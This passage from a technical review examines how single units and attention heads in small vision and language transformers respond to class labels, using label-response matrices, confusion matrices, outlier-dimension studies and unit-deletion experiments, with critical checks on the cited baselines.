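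With a linear head without biases, a signed unit can have at most two noise-free clusters, and a unit that is never negative can have at most one. The block outputs average 3.3 to 4.9 clusters, above the limit of two, so some noise is unavoidable. The feedforward hidden layer, where GELU removes nearly all negative values, averages 1.34 clusters, close to the limit of one. This suggests that Koresh and colleagues read these units after the GELU, although their description does not make this clear.

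However, the limits explain only a small part of the noise. Five clusters of three labels, which is about the average in block 7, need at least 36 noise entries if the head has no biases, but the average matrix has 417. Two feedforward clusters of average size need about 3, but the average is 58. Most of the noise must come from how the unit's class means and the head's weights happen to line up.

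The head also affects the counts. For the same feedforward layer, Koresh and colleagues report 58 noise entries at a threshold of 0.3 and, elsewhere in the paper, 79.6 at 0.35. With cluster entries included, the totals are about 62 and 83. Raising the threshold cannot increase the total for a single set of matrices, so the two totals must come from different matrices. The heads were trained with different settings, which probably explains the gap. If so, retraining the head can change the count by a third or more even when the encoder is unchanged.

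### How attention heads divide the labels

Each of an attention head's 64 units has only a few labels in its clusters, but the labels are spread unevenly over the four heads. To measure this, Koresh and colleagues trained a classifier head on the attention output of block 7, reaching 78.6% accuracy, and computed a matrix for each of the 256 units from the training images. For every label, they counted how many of each attention head's 64 matrices had that label in a cluster. They assigned the label to an attention head if that head's count was at least twice the count for each of the other three.

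In block 7, 74 of the 100 labels met this condition, split 23, 15, 15 and 21 among the four heads. All four heads have the same design, and nobody assigns labels to them. Koresh and colleagues call this split spontaneous symmetry breaking, a physics term for a system that settles into unequal parts although its rules favour none of them.

Some labels would pass the rule by chance because the counts are small. An average unit at the attention output has 4.1 labels in its clusters, so an average label appears only about 2.6 times among a head's 64 matrices. If the labels fell on units at random, with the counts following a Poisson distribution, about 24 labels would have one head with at least twice the count of any other, far fewer than the 74 observed. Raising the required factor from 1.5 to 2.5 widens the gap, because the number expected by chance falls from about 47 to about 10, while Koresh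 and colleagues found about 70 labels throughout that range.

In a second check, which doesn't depend on the threshold, Koresh and colleagues fed the classifier from one attention head at a time and measured its accuracy on test images that hadn't been used to assign labels to heads. For labels assigned to a head, accuracy was consistently higher with that head than with any of the other three.

In block 6, only 39 labels met the condition. One head had 26 of them (the paper's text gives 23, but only 26 fits the total), and the others had 4, 5 and 4. If the counts in block 6 are about as small as those in block 7, chance would give each head about 6 labels, so three of the four show no specialisation. The rule also doesn't correct for a head whose units have more labels in their clusters overall. Such a head would collect labels without favouring any in particular, which may account for part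 of the 26.

Results on Flowers-102 were similar, but assigned labels began to appear in an earlier block. The number of assigned labels, out of 102, was 7 in block 4, 24 in block 5, 50 in block 6 and 68 in block 7. But in a related model trained on CIFAR-10, no single head dominated the accuracy of any label. Koresh and colleagues suggest that with only ten labels, every head has enough capacity for all of them.

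The full network was also slightly more accurate on labels assigned to a head, averaging 82% compared with 78% for the rest. Its accuracy was about 86% on labels assigned in both block 6 and block 7. Koresh and colleagues conclude that the division of labour improves accuracy. It is just as plausible that a label's distinctive appearance makes it both easy to classify and easy for one head to separate.

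### Why similar labels end up in the same head

Each head's labels tend to include whole groups of related labels. The first head's 23 labels include all five labels of two CIFAR-100 super-classes and four of a third. The fourth head's 21 labels include one complete super-class. In block 6, the only complete super-class belongs to the head with 26 labels. For comparison, 50,000 simulated random selections of 25 labels contained an average of 0.015 complete super-classes each.

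Random labels are a weak comparison, though, because images of related labels look alike before any network processes them. Comparison with an untrained encoder would show how much of the grouping comes from the images. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) made such a comparison in *Modularity in Transformers* for single units in ViT-Base, a much larger vision transformer. They scored each feedforward unit by comparing its average absolute activation on one CIFAR-100 super-class with its average on the whole dataset, and selected roughly the top 12.5% for each super-class. Related super-classes, such as insects and other invertebrates, shared many of their selected units.

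Pochinkov and colleagues then repeated the selection in a version of the model with random weights, and the overall pattern of overlaps looked quite similar. Training shrank the most extreme overlaps, roughly in line with how dissimilar the classes were, and some related pairs that had shared few units, such as the two super-classes of vehicles, came to share many more. Although the experiment used only one set of random weights, the result suggests that some of the grouping in the attention heads of CCT-7/3x1 might also appear without training.

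Heads can also specialise without labels. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports that individual heads in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images alone, already capture different kinds of content within an image. Averaged over a dataset, however, nearly all of its heads concentrate on the centre. Adding new terms to the training objective made different heads attend to different regions. The apparent division by label in CCT-7/3x1 could therefore be a division by shape, colour or position that happens to separate the labels. Koresh and colleagues compared the heads' attention maps with the input images. The map of the head that recognised the label closely resembled the image in only a small fraction of cases, too few for the resemblance to serve as a measure.

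*Head Pursuit* (2025) studied attention heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which combines an image encoder with a language model. It selected the 32 heads most relevant to each image dataset, including handwritten digits and house numbers. Inverting the outputs of these heads severely disrupted classification, while inverting 32 random heads from the same layers had much less effect or none. This is evidence that the selected heads specialise in a whole task, which is coarser than specialising in individual labels within a dataset.

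### Matrices for whole heads

The whole-head matrices of Gross and colleagues sum the fields of all the units in a head, rather than treating each unit separately. In block 7, these matrices had an average of 36.5 clusters, nearly all containing just one label each, and only 12.5 noise entries. About three quarters of the above-threshold entries were inside clusters, compared with about one in twenty for a single unit at the same place.

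Gross and colleagues also trained versions of the model with 8, 16 and 32 heads in the last block. That block has 256 attention units in every version, so versions with more heads have fewer units per head. Comparing these versions with the single-unit figures from Koresh and colleagues' separately trained model shows how the matrix changes as more units contribute to it.

| Units feeding the matrix | Clusters | Labels per cluster | Noise entries | Signal-to-noise ratio |
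|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 137 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 11.8 | 1.3 | 139 | 10.7 |
| 16 | 15.4 | 1.2 | 55 | 30.9 |
| 32 | 30.5 | 1.1 | 11 | 247 |
| 64 | 36.5 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 277 |

(For the version with 64 units per head, the paper also gives a ratio of 14.8 in another place. That figure uses a noise of 0.1, but the formula gives 0.005, which supports 277.)

The full network classified about 81% of images correctly in all four versions, so the large differences in the ratio reflect how the researchers grouped the units.

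The change comes from adding the units' fields together. Suppose that each unit sends an average field of 0.1 to the correct output, and that its fields on the wrong outputs scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. In a single unit, the correct field is too small to stand out from the wrong ones. Across 64 units, the correct fields add up to 6.4, while the wrong ones, if independent, partly cancel and their standard deviation grows only to 2.4. The sum can also have a separate strong entry for each of dozens of labels, whereas a single unit's matrix is just the product of two lists.

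The identity of a label is therefore much clearer in the combined activity of a head than in a typical unit. For the first head in block 7, the whole-head matrix closely matches the average of the 64 single-unit matrices, which is evidence that this clarity doesn't come from only a few very strong units. Dividing each single-unit matrix by its own largest entry gives every unit the same influence on the average, so the pattern must be present across many units. This comparison covers only one head, at two thresholds.

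The whole-head matrices also follow the network's progress better than the single-unit ones do:

| Block | Accuracy from attention output | Clusters per head | Noise entries | Heads per label | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 25.7 | 235 | 1.4 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 44.2% | 29.2 | 221 | 1.5 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 57.8% | 57.2 | 199 | 2.8 | 32.8 |
| 4 | 63.5% | 59.7 | 146 | 2.9 | 44.9 |
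| 5 | 67.6% | 55.0 | 53 | 2.4 | 102 |
| 6 | 72.8% | 45.2 | 40 | 1.9 | 112 |
| 7 | 78.0% | 36.5 | 12.5 | 1.5 | 277 |

Between blocks 3 and 6, the whole-head ratio more than tripled, while the single-unit ratio at the block outputs barely changed. The comparison isn't exact because the two series come from different places in the block. But the results fit the idea that later blocks improve how units work together more than they improve the typical unit.

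The number of heads per label rises and then falls. The average label appears in the matrices of about three of the four heads in block 4, and in one or two by block 7. This fall is consistent with the growing division of labour that Koresh and colleagues found. However, a low number alone doesn't prove specialisation, because the number is even lower in block 1, where most labels are still hard to recognise from any head.

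When a network has many small heads, they divide the labels less exclusively. In the version with 32 heads, a label appeared in about five of them. Gross and colleagues conclude that such a network works through partly overlapping sets of labels and doesn't depend on symmetry breaking between heads.

### Other groups and larger models

All the label-response matrices described here come from Kanter's group, and no other group seems to have repeated the transformer measurements. CCT-7/3x1 and the images it classifies are tiny by current standards, and Gross and colleagues call for tests on other kinds of transformer and on larger images. Other groups use different measures, so their research can't confirm the cluster counts, but it is relevant to how widely the general picture applies.

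In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the feedforward units that most influence the predictions of ViT-B-16, a 12-layer model trained on ImageNet. They built a path with one unit from each layer. To score a path, they scaled its units together from zero to their actual values and added up the effect on the probability of the correct label along the way. Images of the same category tended to share influential units, and similar categories had similar paths. This agrees with the super-class pattern in CCT-7/3x1, although a unit can influence a prediction without being selective for the label.

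Trends in selectivity across blocks may depend on how a model was trained. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues used an older method that scores each unit separately to compare ViT-B-16 with a nearly identical model pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. Both models ended up classifying ImageNet, but their influential units had almost opposite distributions over the 12 layers. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues found something similar for units that respond to lines at particular angles. The training objective affected this selectivity more than any other factor they examined, and models with the same objective peaked at similar relative depths whatever their size. The trend from block 1 to block 7 in CCT-7/3x1 may therefore be specific to networks trained directly on labels.

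Layer averages can hide the effects of model size. Dravid and colleagues compared vision models with between 80 million and 5 billion parameters and counted their Rosetta units, which are units that recur across models. The number of Rosetta units grew roughly as the total number of units to the power of 0.5 to 0.7, so larger models had more of them, but as a smaller share of all units. For the OpenCLIP models, they used a language model to judge from each unit's 20 most activating images whether the unit responded to one coherent visual feature. As the models grew, the share of units that passed this test rose among the Rosetta units and fell among the others.

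An average over all units would mostly reflect the large and increasingly mixed majority. Koresh and colleagues report little beyond averages for the 256 units of each block, and a mean of 417 noise entries could come from a few very clean units among many noisy ones. The full distribution for each block would show whether such clean units exist, and computing it would require no new training.

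## Measurements in language encoders

Kanter's group has measured the units of BERT-6 with label-response matrices, as in the image classifiers, and with confusion matrices. A confusion matrix counts which label scores highest when only one unit feeds the head, so it shows how well a single unit would classify inputs alone.

### Label-response matrices in BERT-6

Tzach and colleagues fine-tuned the model on FewRel and on DBpedia, a set of texts in 14 categories, then computed label-response matrices for the 768 units at the output of each block. With all of DBpedia's training data, the first block gave almost the same accuracy as the last, so they cut the data to 100 training texts per category to make the differences between blocks clearer. They used a threshold of 0.6, twice the usual value for images.

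| Block | FewRel accuracy | Labels in clusters | Noise entries | Signal-to-noise ratio | DBpedia accuracy | Labels in clusters | Noise entries | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 3.5 | 151 | 1.5 | 82.8% | 2.3 | 20.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 54% | 2.6 | 71 | 2.4 | 92.7% | 1.8 | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 59% | 2.5 | 54 | 3.0 | 94.7% | 1.7 | 9.7 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.0 | 31 | 4.1 | 97.0% | 1.5 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
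| 5 | 63% | 1.6 | 17 | 6.0 | 97.8% | 1.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 64% | 1.5 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 97.9% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.9 |

The signal-to-noise ratio rises at every block on both datasets, more steadily than in the image transformer. It rises because noise falls faster than signal. On FewRel, the average unit loses more than half of its labels and over 90% of its noise entries between the first block and the last.

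A unit with only one or two labels in its clusters is not necessarily a detector, because most of its strong fields may lie outside those clusters. In block 6, the clusters of an average FewRel unit contain fewer than two strong fields, compared with 12.5 noise fields outside them. Only about 12% of the unit's strong fields are therefore in clusters, similar to the 9% in the last block of the image transformer. The share is about 36% for DBpedia, partly because its 14-label matrix has far fewer fields where noise can occur.

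Whole attention heads again give a clearer result. When Tzach and colleagues connected all 64 units of one head in the sixth block, the average matrix had about 21 of the 64 FewRel labels in clusters and only 6 noise entries. The number of labels in clusters ranged from 7 to 33 across heads. Labels that appeared in the clusters of more heads tended to have higher accuracy.

### One unit and 30,522 possible words

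Rosner and colleagues built their confusion matrix from units at the attention output of the sixth block. They trained a new head on the frozen network, as for a label-response matrix, but trained it to fill in masked words from 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. They then silenced all but one of the 768 units, went through 90,000 validation samples, masked each word in turn, and recorded the word with the highest score. A "word" can also be part of a word or a punctuation mark. Entry $(i,j)$ is the number of times word $j$ scored highest when the masked word was $i$.

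A unit recognises a word if it gets at least one occurrence right. Rosner and colleagues report three averages for single units:

- The unit recognised about 3.7 words.
- It got 40.5% of the occurrences of a recognised word right, averaged over those words.
- When its answer was one of the recognised words, that answer was correct about 3% of the time. They call this the diagonal confidence.

The last two figures are so different because a unit predicts one of its few recognised words for almost every masked word. It therefore correctly predicts many occurrences of those words, but nearly all its predictions are wrong. Since almost every prediction is a recognised word, 3% is also roughly the unit's accuracy over all masked words.

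That is about 900 times better than picking from 30,522 words at random, but always answering with a common word is a much stronger baseline. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found that "the" and "a" together were the correct next word 7.5% of the time in 50,000 Wikipedia passages (*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*). If "the" accounts for at least half of these cases, always answering "the" would be right about 4% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two studies sampled words differently, but an average unit in BERT-6 may well do worse than always answering "the". This isn't surprising, since the head learned its weights with all 768 units connected.

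### Testing the random-guess baseline

For FewRel, Rosner and colleagues fine-tuned the model and trained a head with a single linear layer and biases. They counted a unit as recognising a label if it classified at least one of the label's 70 test sentences correctly. The average unit recognised 4.5 of the 64 labels, with an average accuracy of 0.36 on them.

They compare these accuracies with random guessing among the recognised answers, which gives 1/3.7, or 0.27, for words and 1/4.5, or 0.22, for FewRel. To see whether this is fair, consider a classifier that ignores its input and chooses label $j$ with probability $p_j$. Its accuracy on label $j$ is then $p_j$, and

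$$\sum_j \text{accuracy}_j=\sum_j p_j=1 .$$

If a unit recognises $k$ labels, its average accuracy on them is $1/k$, even if it strongly favours one. The baseline is therefore right for any one unit.

Averaging over units causes the difficulty, because the average of $1/k$ is at least as large as 1 divided by the average $k$. Suppose that 25% of units recognise one word, 30% recognise four and 45% recognise five. The average is 3.7 words, which matches the measured value, but the average of $1/k$ is 0.415. Units unaffected by their input would then score slightly higher than the measured 0.405.

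Whether this matters depends on how Rosner and colleagues averaged, and their description fits two methods. If they pooled the recognised words of all units before averaging, 0.27 is the correct baseline. If they computed an average for each unit and then averaged those, 0.27 is too low.

The FewRel result is probably safer, because the paper reports little variation between groups of units in that analysis. If the number of recognised labels had a standard deviation of 1.5 across units, the corrected baseline would be about 0.25, still well below 0.36. Repeating the experiment with shuffled activations would settle the question for both tasks.

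Accuracy over all the labels puts the result in proportion. Getting 36% right on 4.5 labels and nothing right on the other 59.5 gives

$$\frac{4.5\times 0.36}{64}\approx 2.5\%,$$

compared with 1.6% for a classifier that ignores its input. This is about 113 correct sentences out of 4,480, instead of 70. The 2.5% may itself be an overestimate if the averages were computed unit by unit, because units that recognise few labels tend to have high accuracy on them.

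### Adding more units

As Rosner and colleagues connected more units, the average accuracy on recognised words first fell and then rose. It was lowest at about 12 units for words and 6 for FewRel. The table shows the results for words. Its last column is the number of recognised words times their average accuracy, which is approximately the sum of the accuracies on all words.

| Units connected | Words recognised | Average accuracy on them | Confidence | Summed accuracy |
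|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.405 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 0.233 | not given | 1.9 |
| 64 (one head) | 3,507 | 0.043 | 0.18 | 151 |
| 128 (two heads) | 9,867 | 0.093 | 0.29 | 918 |
| 256 (four heads) | 18,061 | 0.209 | 0.46 | 3,775 |
| 768 (all heads) | 23,188 | 0.365 | 0.61 | 8,464 |

Rosner and colleagues explain the turning point by two opposing effects of adding units. More units mean more possible answers, which lowers the accuracy of a random guess. But the fields from several units can also add up to the right answer when no single unit would give it, and this effect outweighs the first once there are enough units.

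The summed accuracy rises with every row, so the classifier never gets worse as units are added. The average falls at first because the number of recognised words grows faster than the summed accuracy. Adding a second unit more than doubles the number of words but raises the sum by only about a quarter. Later, the classifier starts to run out of new words to recognise, so further improvement has to come from higher accuracy on the words it already recognises. This would also explain why the turning point comes earlier for FewRel, which has only 64 labels, about 62 of which are recognised with 64 units.

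Cooperation between units appears only in larger groups. If a group's contribution is measured as its summed accuracy minus the chance value of 1, one unit contributes about 0.5 and a pair about 0.9, slightly less than two units contribute separately. A head of 64 units contributes about 150, nearly five times as much as 64 units contribute separately.

Rosner and colleagues got almost the same results with a group of units from one head as with a group taken at random from all twelve. The heads learn different words, but with a lot of overlap. Each head recognised about 3,500 words, and together they recognised 13,243, so on average about three heads recognised each of these words. Most of the words that no head recognised were rare.

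### How much of the result comes from geometry

The convex hull described earlier gives the maximum number of labels that can score highest under the FewRel head's weights and biases. Rosner and colleagues found that the number of recognised labels was very close to this limit for 25 single units, but further below it for 20 pairs and 20 groups of four. They take this gap as a sign that learning isn't optimal, since the trained encoder never produces some of the activations that would make other labels score highest.

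The close match for single units provides little evidence about learning. With random weights and biases, about 5 of 64 labels can win, so an average of 4.5 recognised labels is roughly what geometry alone would allow. Rosner and colleagues also found that the limit was similar for a randomly initialised BERT-6 and a fine-tuned one.

Training did bring the network closer to the limit. The untrained network predicted only about two labels, no matter how many units were connected. Its activations evidently vary so little between sentences that they stay within the ranges where one or two labels are predicted. Fine-tuning spreads the sentences over more of the available ranges and, to some extent, puts those with the same label in the same range.

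The untrained network also shows why accuracy on recognised labels can mislead unless it is read together with the number of labels recognised. A classifier that recognises two labels while ignoring its input has an average accuracy of 0.5 on them, higher than the 0.36 of a trained unit.

Rosner and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from one small model and one classification task. A version trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, gave similar results with slightly lower accuracy.

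### Tasks with two labels

A single unit can separate labels much better when there are only two. The best-known example is the "sentiment neuron" that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one step at a time, solely to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units.

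Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, searched eight transformers for individual units that encode output labels. They focused on outlier dimensions, which are units whose variance is at least five times the average. After fine-tuning each model on a two-label task, they took the unit with the highest variance in the final sentence vector and used it alone to predict the label, with a threshold chosen on the training data.

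The table covers five tasks. In SST-2, the model judges whether a film review is positive. In QNLI, it judges whether a text answers a question, and in RTE, whether one sentence follows from another. In MRPC, it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in QQP, whether two questions do. Each cell gives the percentage correct for the full model and then for the single unit, averaged over four training runs.

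| Model | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92 → 92 | 88 → 86 | 62 → 60 | 79 → 74 | 89 → 87 |
| ALBERT | 92 → 84 | 91 → 88 | 67 → 63 | 87 → 80 | 90 → 85 |
| Pythia-160M | 89 → 87 | 85 → 83 | 62 → 50 | 75 → 68 | 89 → 86 |
| Pythia-410M | 95 → 92 | 91 → 91 | 72 → 48 | 80 → 63 | 86 → 80 |
| BERT | 92 → 78 | 90 → 70 | 61 → 56 | 85 → 76 | 90 → 68 |
| RoBERTa | 94 → 64 | 93 → 60 | 77 → 70 | 86 → 81 | 91 → 82 |
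| DistilBERT | 90 → 54 | 86 → 66 | 55 → 52 | 82 → 75 | 89 → 72 |
| Pythia-70M | 87 → 73 | 80 → 63 | 55 → 54 | 71 → 69 | 87 → 71 |

In GPT-2, a single unit does almost as well as the full model on most tasks. In DistilBERT, the unit barely beats chance on SST-2, although the full model gets 90%. A small drop from the full model to the unit doesn't always mean the unit works well. On MRPC, always giving the more common answer is 68.38% accurate, so the units of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M have learned essentially nothing useful. On RTE, some of the full models are themselves close to chance.

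A lower-variance unit often performs better than the highest-variance one. On QNLI, BERT's highest-variance unit scores 70%, but the unit with the fifth-highest variance comes within about half a percentage point of the full model. When Rudman and colleagues tried every unit and kept the best for each task, the average was 82% for BERT and 88% for RoBERTa, compared with 84% and 88% for the full models. The main exception was Pythia-70M, whose best units averaged 68%, compared with 76% for the full model.

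These maxima are probably somewhat too high because Rudman and colleagues appear to have picked the best unit using the same validation results they report, and most of the models have 768 units to choose from. The best unit beat the full model in seven cases. Five were on RTE, where the models are weakest and a lucky choice of unit is most likely to matter.

Rudman and colleagues also found that high-variance units usually classified better than others, although the link was weak on RTE and MRPC. Their method may exaggerate the link slightly. They tried thresholds at each unit's mean and at steps of 0.5 on either side, so the mean was the only useful threshold for a unit with very small variance. But fine-tuning is a plausible cause of the link, because moving the activations for two labels far apart makes the difference between labels a large part of a unit's variance.

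### Why 64 labels are so much harder

Suppose a unit's values for each label are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation for every label, and the labels are equally common. Let $L$ be the distance between the lowest and highest class means, in standard deviations. With two labels, the best threshold is halfway between the means, and its accuracy is $\Phi(L/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 2.8 gives 92%, about the accuracy of GPT-2's unit on SST-2.

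Now place 64 labels within the same distance. At each activation, the best possible classifier chooses the label whose distribution is highest there. Its accuracy is the area under the upper outline of all 64 curves, divided by 64. That outline is at most half a bell curve at each end with a plateau of height $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ in between, so

$$\text{accuracy}\le\frac{1+L/\sqrt{2\pi}}{64}.$$

When $L=2.8$, a unit can separate two labels almost perfectly, but its accuracy for 64 labels is at most 3.3%, even with an ideal readout. To reach 92%, neighbouring class means would have to be about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and all 64 means would span about 220 standard deviations.

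By the same formula, a unit that reaches 2.5% on FewRel must have class means that span at least about 1.6 standard deviations. A threshold between its two most distant labels would then be right about 78% of the time. Ordinary units in BERT-6 could therefore be fairly good at separating selected pairs of labels, even though they are very poor at choosing among all of them.

Training is also more likely to produce single units that separate the labels when there are only two. The prediction depends only on the difference between two scores, which is set by the hidden state's position along one direction. Fine-tuning can push the two labels apart along that direction, and any unit that contributes substantially to it will separate them. A head for 64 labels can use up to 63 independent directions, so a unit that separates some labels will usually fail to separate many others.

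### Several classes in different ranges of one unit

A unit could still serve several labels if each had its own range of activations. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose this as a better description of units that respond to more than one class. They measured units near the end of several language models, including BERT and GPT-2, both fine-tuned for the tasks, and Llama-3.2-3B, which wasn't. For each class $c$, they assigned a unit the range

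$$[\mu_c-2.5\,\sigma_c,\ \mu_c+2.5\,\sigma_c],$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations for that class. The activations for a single class were close to normally distributed, so the range covers almost 99% of them.

One example is unit 1525 in the Llama model, measured on news articles. Science and technology articles near the middle of that class's range were about microprocessors. Those near the upper end leaned towards business, with topics such as subscription plans, and those near the lower end included world news and sport. This suggests that content changes gradually with the unit's activation. The evidence is informal because the language model that identified the themes had been given each article's position in the range.

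Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between classes as limited, but in their results it depends heavily on the model. The table gives the share of class pairs with less than 25% overlap, followed by the share with more than 75%.

| Model | DBpedia | Emotions | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86%, 4% | 56%, 12% | 52%, 13% |
| GPT-2 | 67%, 9% | 22%, 26% | 23%, 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27%, 24% | 4%, 42% | 18%, 28% |

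Most pairs are nearly separate for BERT on DBpedia, but hardly any are for Llama on the emotions dataset. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, because BERT and GPT-2 had learned to distinguish these classes, but the models also differ in size and design.

Even where the distributions differ clearly, the assigned ranges can overlap a great deal. If two classes have equal spread, their ranges are separate only when the means are at least 5 standard deviations apart. When the means are 2 standard deviations apart, the AUC is already 0.92, yet the ranges share 60% of their length, and an activation in the shared part fits both classes. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports a similar overlap among the categories of tokens that activate a unit, with the mixture becoming more uniform only at higher activations.

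Haider and colleagues tested the ranges by zeroing activations only when they fell within a target class's range, and compared this with zeroing the same units completely. In GPT-2 on DBpedia, both methods cut accuracy on the target class by about 80 percentage points. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 15 points when they zeroed whole units but by only 1.5 when they used ranges. In Llama, accuracy on the other classes still fell by 66 points with ranges, compared with 91 with whole units.

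This is evidence that the ranges carry class information, but some of the advantage would appear anyway, because the range method changes fewer activations on inputs from other classes. Zeroing an equal number of activations at random would be a useful control. The experiment also altered 30% or 50% of all units at once, so it can't show how well any one unit's range works.

### Larger models

The larger language models in recent studies are mostly decoders, which generate text one token at a time, but similar measurements can be made on them. Macocco and colleagues examined eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a unit as an outlier dimension if its activation was among the most extreme 1% in its layer for at least half of all inputs, a different definition from that of Rudman and colleagues. The last layer of each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions among its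 several thousand units.

With only the outlier units connected to the model's own output layer, next-word accuracy ranged from 0 to 7.4%. With an equal number of random units, it never reached 0.1%. Accuracy was highest in OLMo-2-13B, whose 24 outlier units predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 passages. In most of the models, the outlier units acted almost like a constant that favours common words, and the remaining units had to outweigh it when another word fitted better. A unit can therefore strongly affect the output while carrying little information about the particular input.

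Single units in recent models can still appear to distinguish two labels very well. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* tests whether activations show that a model is looking up a website's domain name or IP address in its prompt. The model is asked for one of these in the positive examples and for something else, such as the website's category or the answer to a sum, in the negative ones. For each model, the researchers chose one unit for its causal effect and trained a classifier on it. They then applied the classifier, without retraining, to 500 internet address records from another source and 500 trivia questions.

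| Model | AUC of one unit, original data | AUC of one unit, new data | AUC of whole heads, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.665 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

Three of the units separated the original examples perfectly, but only one of them remained a good classifier on the new data. The unit in Qwen3.5-9B still distinguished the classes somewhat on the new data, but with high and low activations reversed, so a classifier trained on the original data ranked the new examples mostly wrongly. The test was demanding because both the positive and negative examples had changed. Classifiers that used between one and nine whole heads passed it in all five models.

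## Experiments that change selectivity or remove units

To test whether networks depend on selective units, which measuring selectivity alone can't show, researchers have deleted units from trained networks and trained new networks under a penalty on selectivity. Most of these experiments were done before 2025 on convolutional networks, so their results apply to transformers only by analogy.

### Deleting one unit at a time

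Morcos and colleagues deleted single units from three trained networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They deleted each unit by holding its activation at zero for every test image, then compared the resulting drop in performance with the unit's class selectivity index.

For the digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so deleting the more selective units tended to do less damage. In ResNet-50, deleting highly selective units did no more harm than deleting unselective ones. Measuring selectivity with mutual information instead of the index gave similar results.

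This outcome is partly arithmetic. A unit with an index of 1 after a ReLU outputs zero for every image outside one class, so holding it at zero affects only that class and can lower overall accuracy by at most 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 points on ImageNet. An unselective unit is active for all classes, so deleting it can cause errors in any of them. Averaging the damage over all classes therefore biases the comparison against selective units.

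The effect of removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation. Morcos and colleagues found that holding a unit at its average activation did more harm than holding it at zero. That may not hold for a transformer's signed units, for which zero has no special meaning. If a unit's values vary between 4 and 6, setting it to zero moves it far outside its usual range on every input, and the resulting damage is weak evidence of how much label information the unit carried. The unit's average is a safer replacement in that case.

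### Counting the damage class by class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but counted errors separately for each class. In one of their networks, a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, unit 115 in the fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

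Both results can be true because overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. A fall of 0.2 points in an average over 365 classes is a net loss of about 73 points summed across the classes, and those two classes account for 38 of them. Slight gains in some other classes also made the overall fall smaller.

The bed unit was not unusual. For more than half of the units in that layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, and deleting a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50. The largest drop among 365 classes would be well above zero by chance alone, but smaller than these. Suppose that deleting a unit changes 4% of the answers, half of them for the better. With 200 test images per class, chance would then produce a largest drop of about 4 points. The same calculation gives about 9 points for ImageNet, where Zhou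 and colleagues had only 50 images per class, so a 10-point drop there is weaker evidence of a real effect.

A unit's selectivity predicts how much removing it harms a single class better than it predicts the overall harm, although estimates of the link differ. Zhou and colleagues found a particularly strong correlation between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any one class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. If the relationship is roughly linear, a correlation of that size means selectivity explains about 5% of the variation in damage.

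Leavitt and Morcos point out that the class damaged by removing a unit isn't always the class the unit favours. One reason is that a unit can respond to a feature several classes share. The bed unit, for example, supports several labels whose images contain beds, although "bed" isn't among the 365 labels. A high class mean for one label can be a side effect of such a feature.

### How redundancy hides a unit's role

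Deleting units one at a time can also miss a role that several units share. Suppose that, on every otter image, two units each add 2 to the otter label's lead over the next-highest label, and the rest of the network subtracts 1. The lead is then 3. Deleting either unit alone reduces the lead to 1, so every otter image keeps its correct label and each unit appears useless, but deleting both reduces the lead to −1 and every otter image is misclassified.

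Morcos and colleagues argue that dropout encourages a network to copy information into just enough units to withstand the loss of those dropped during training. In their tests, networks trained with dropout barely lost accuracy on the training images until the share of deleted units passed the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on real labels.

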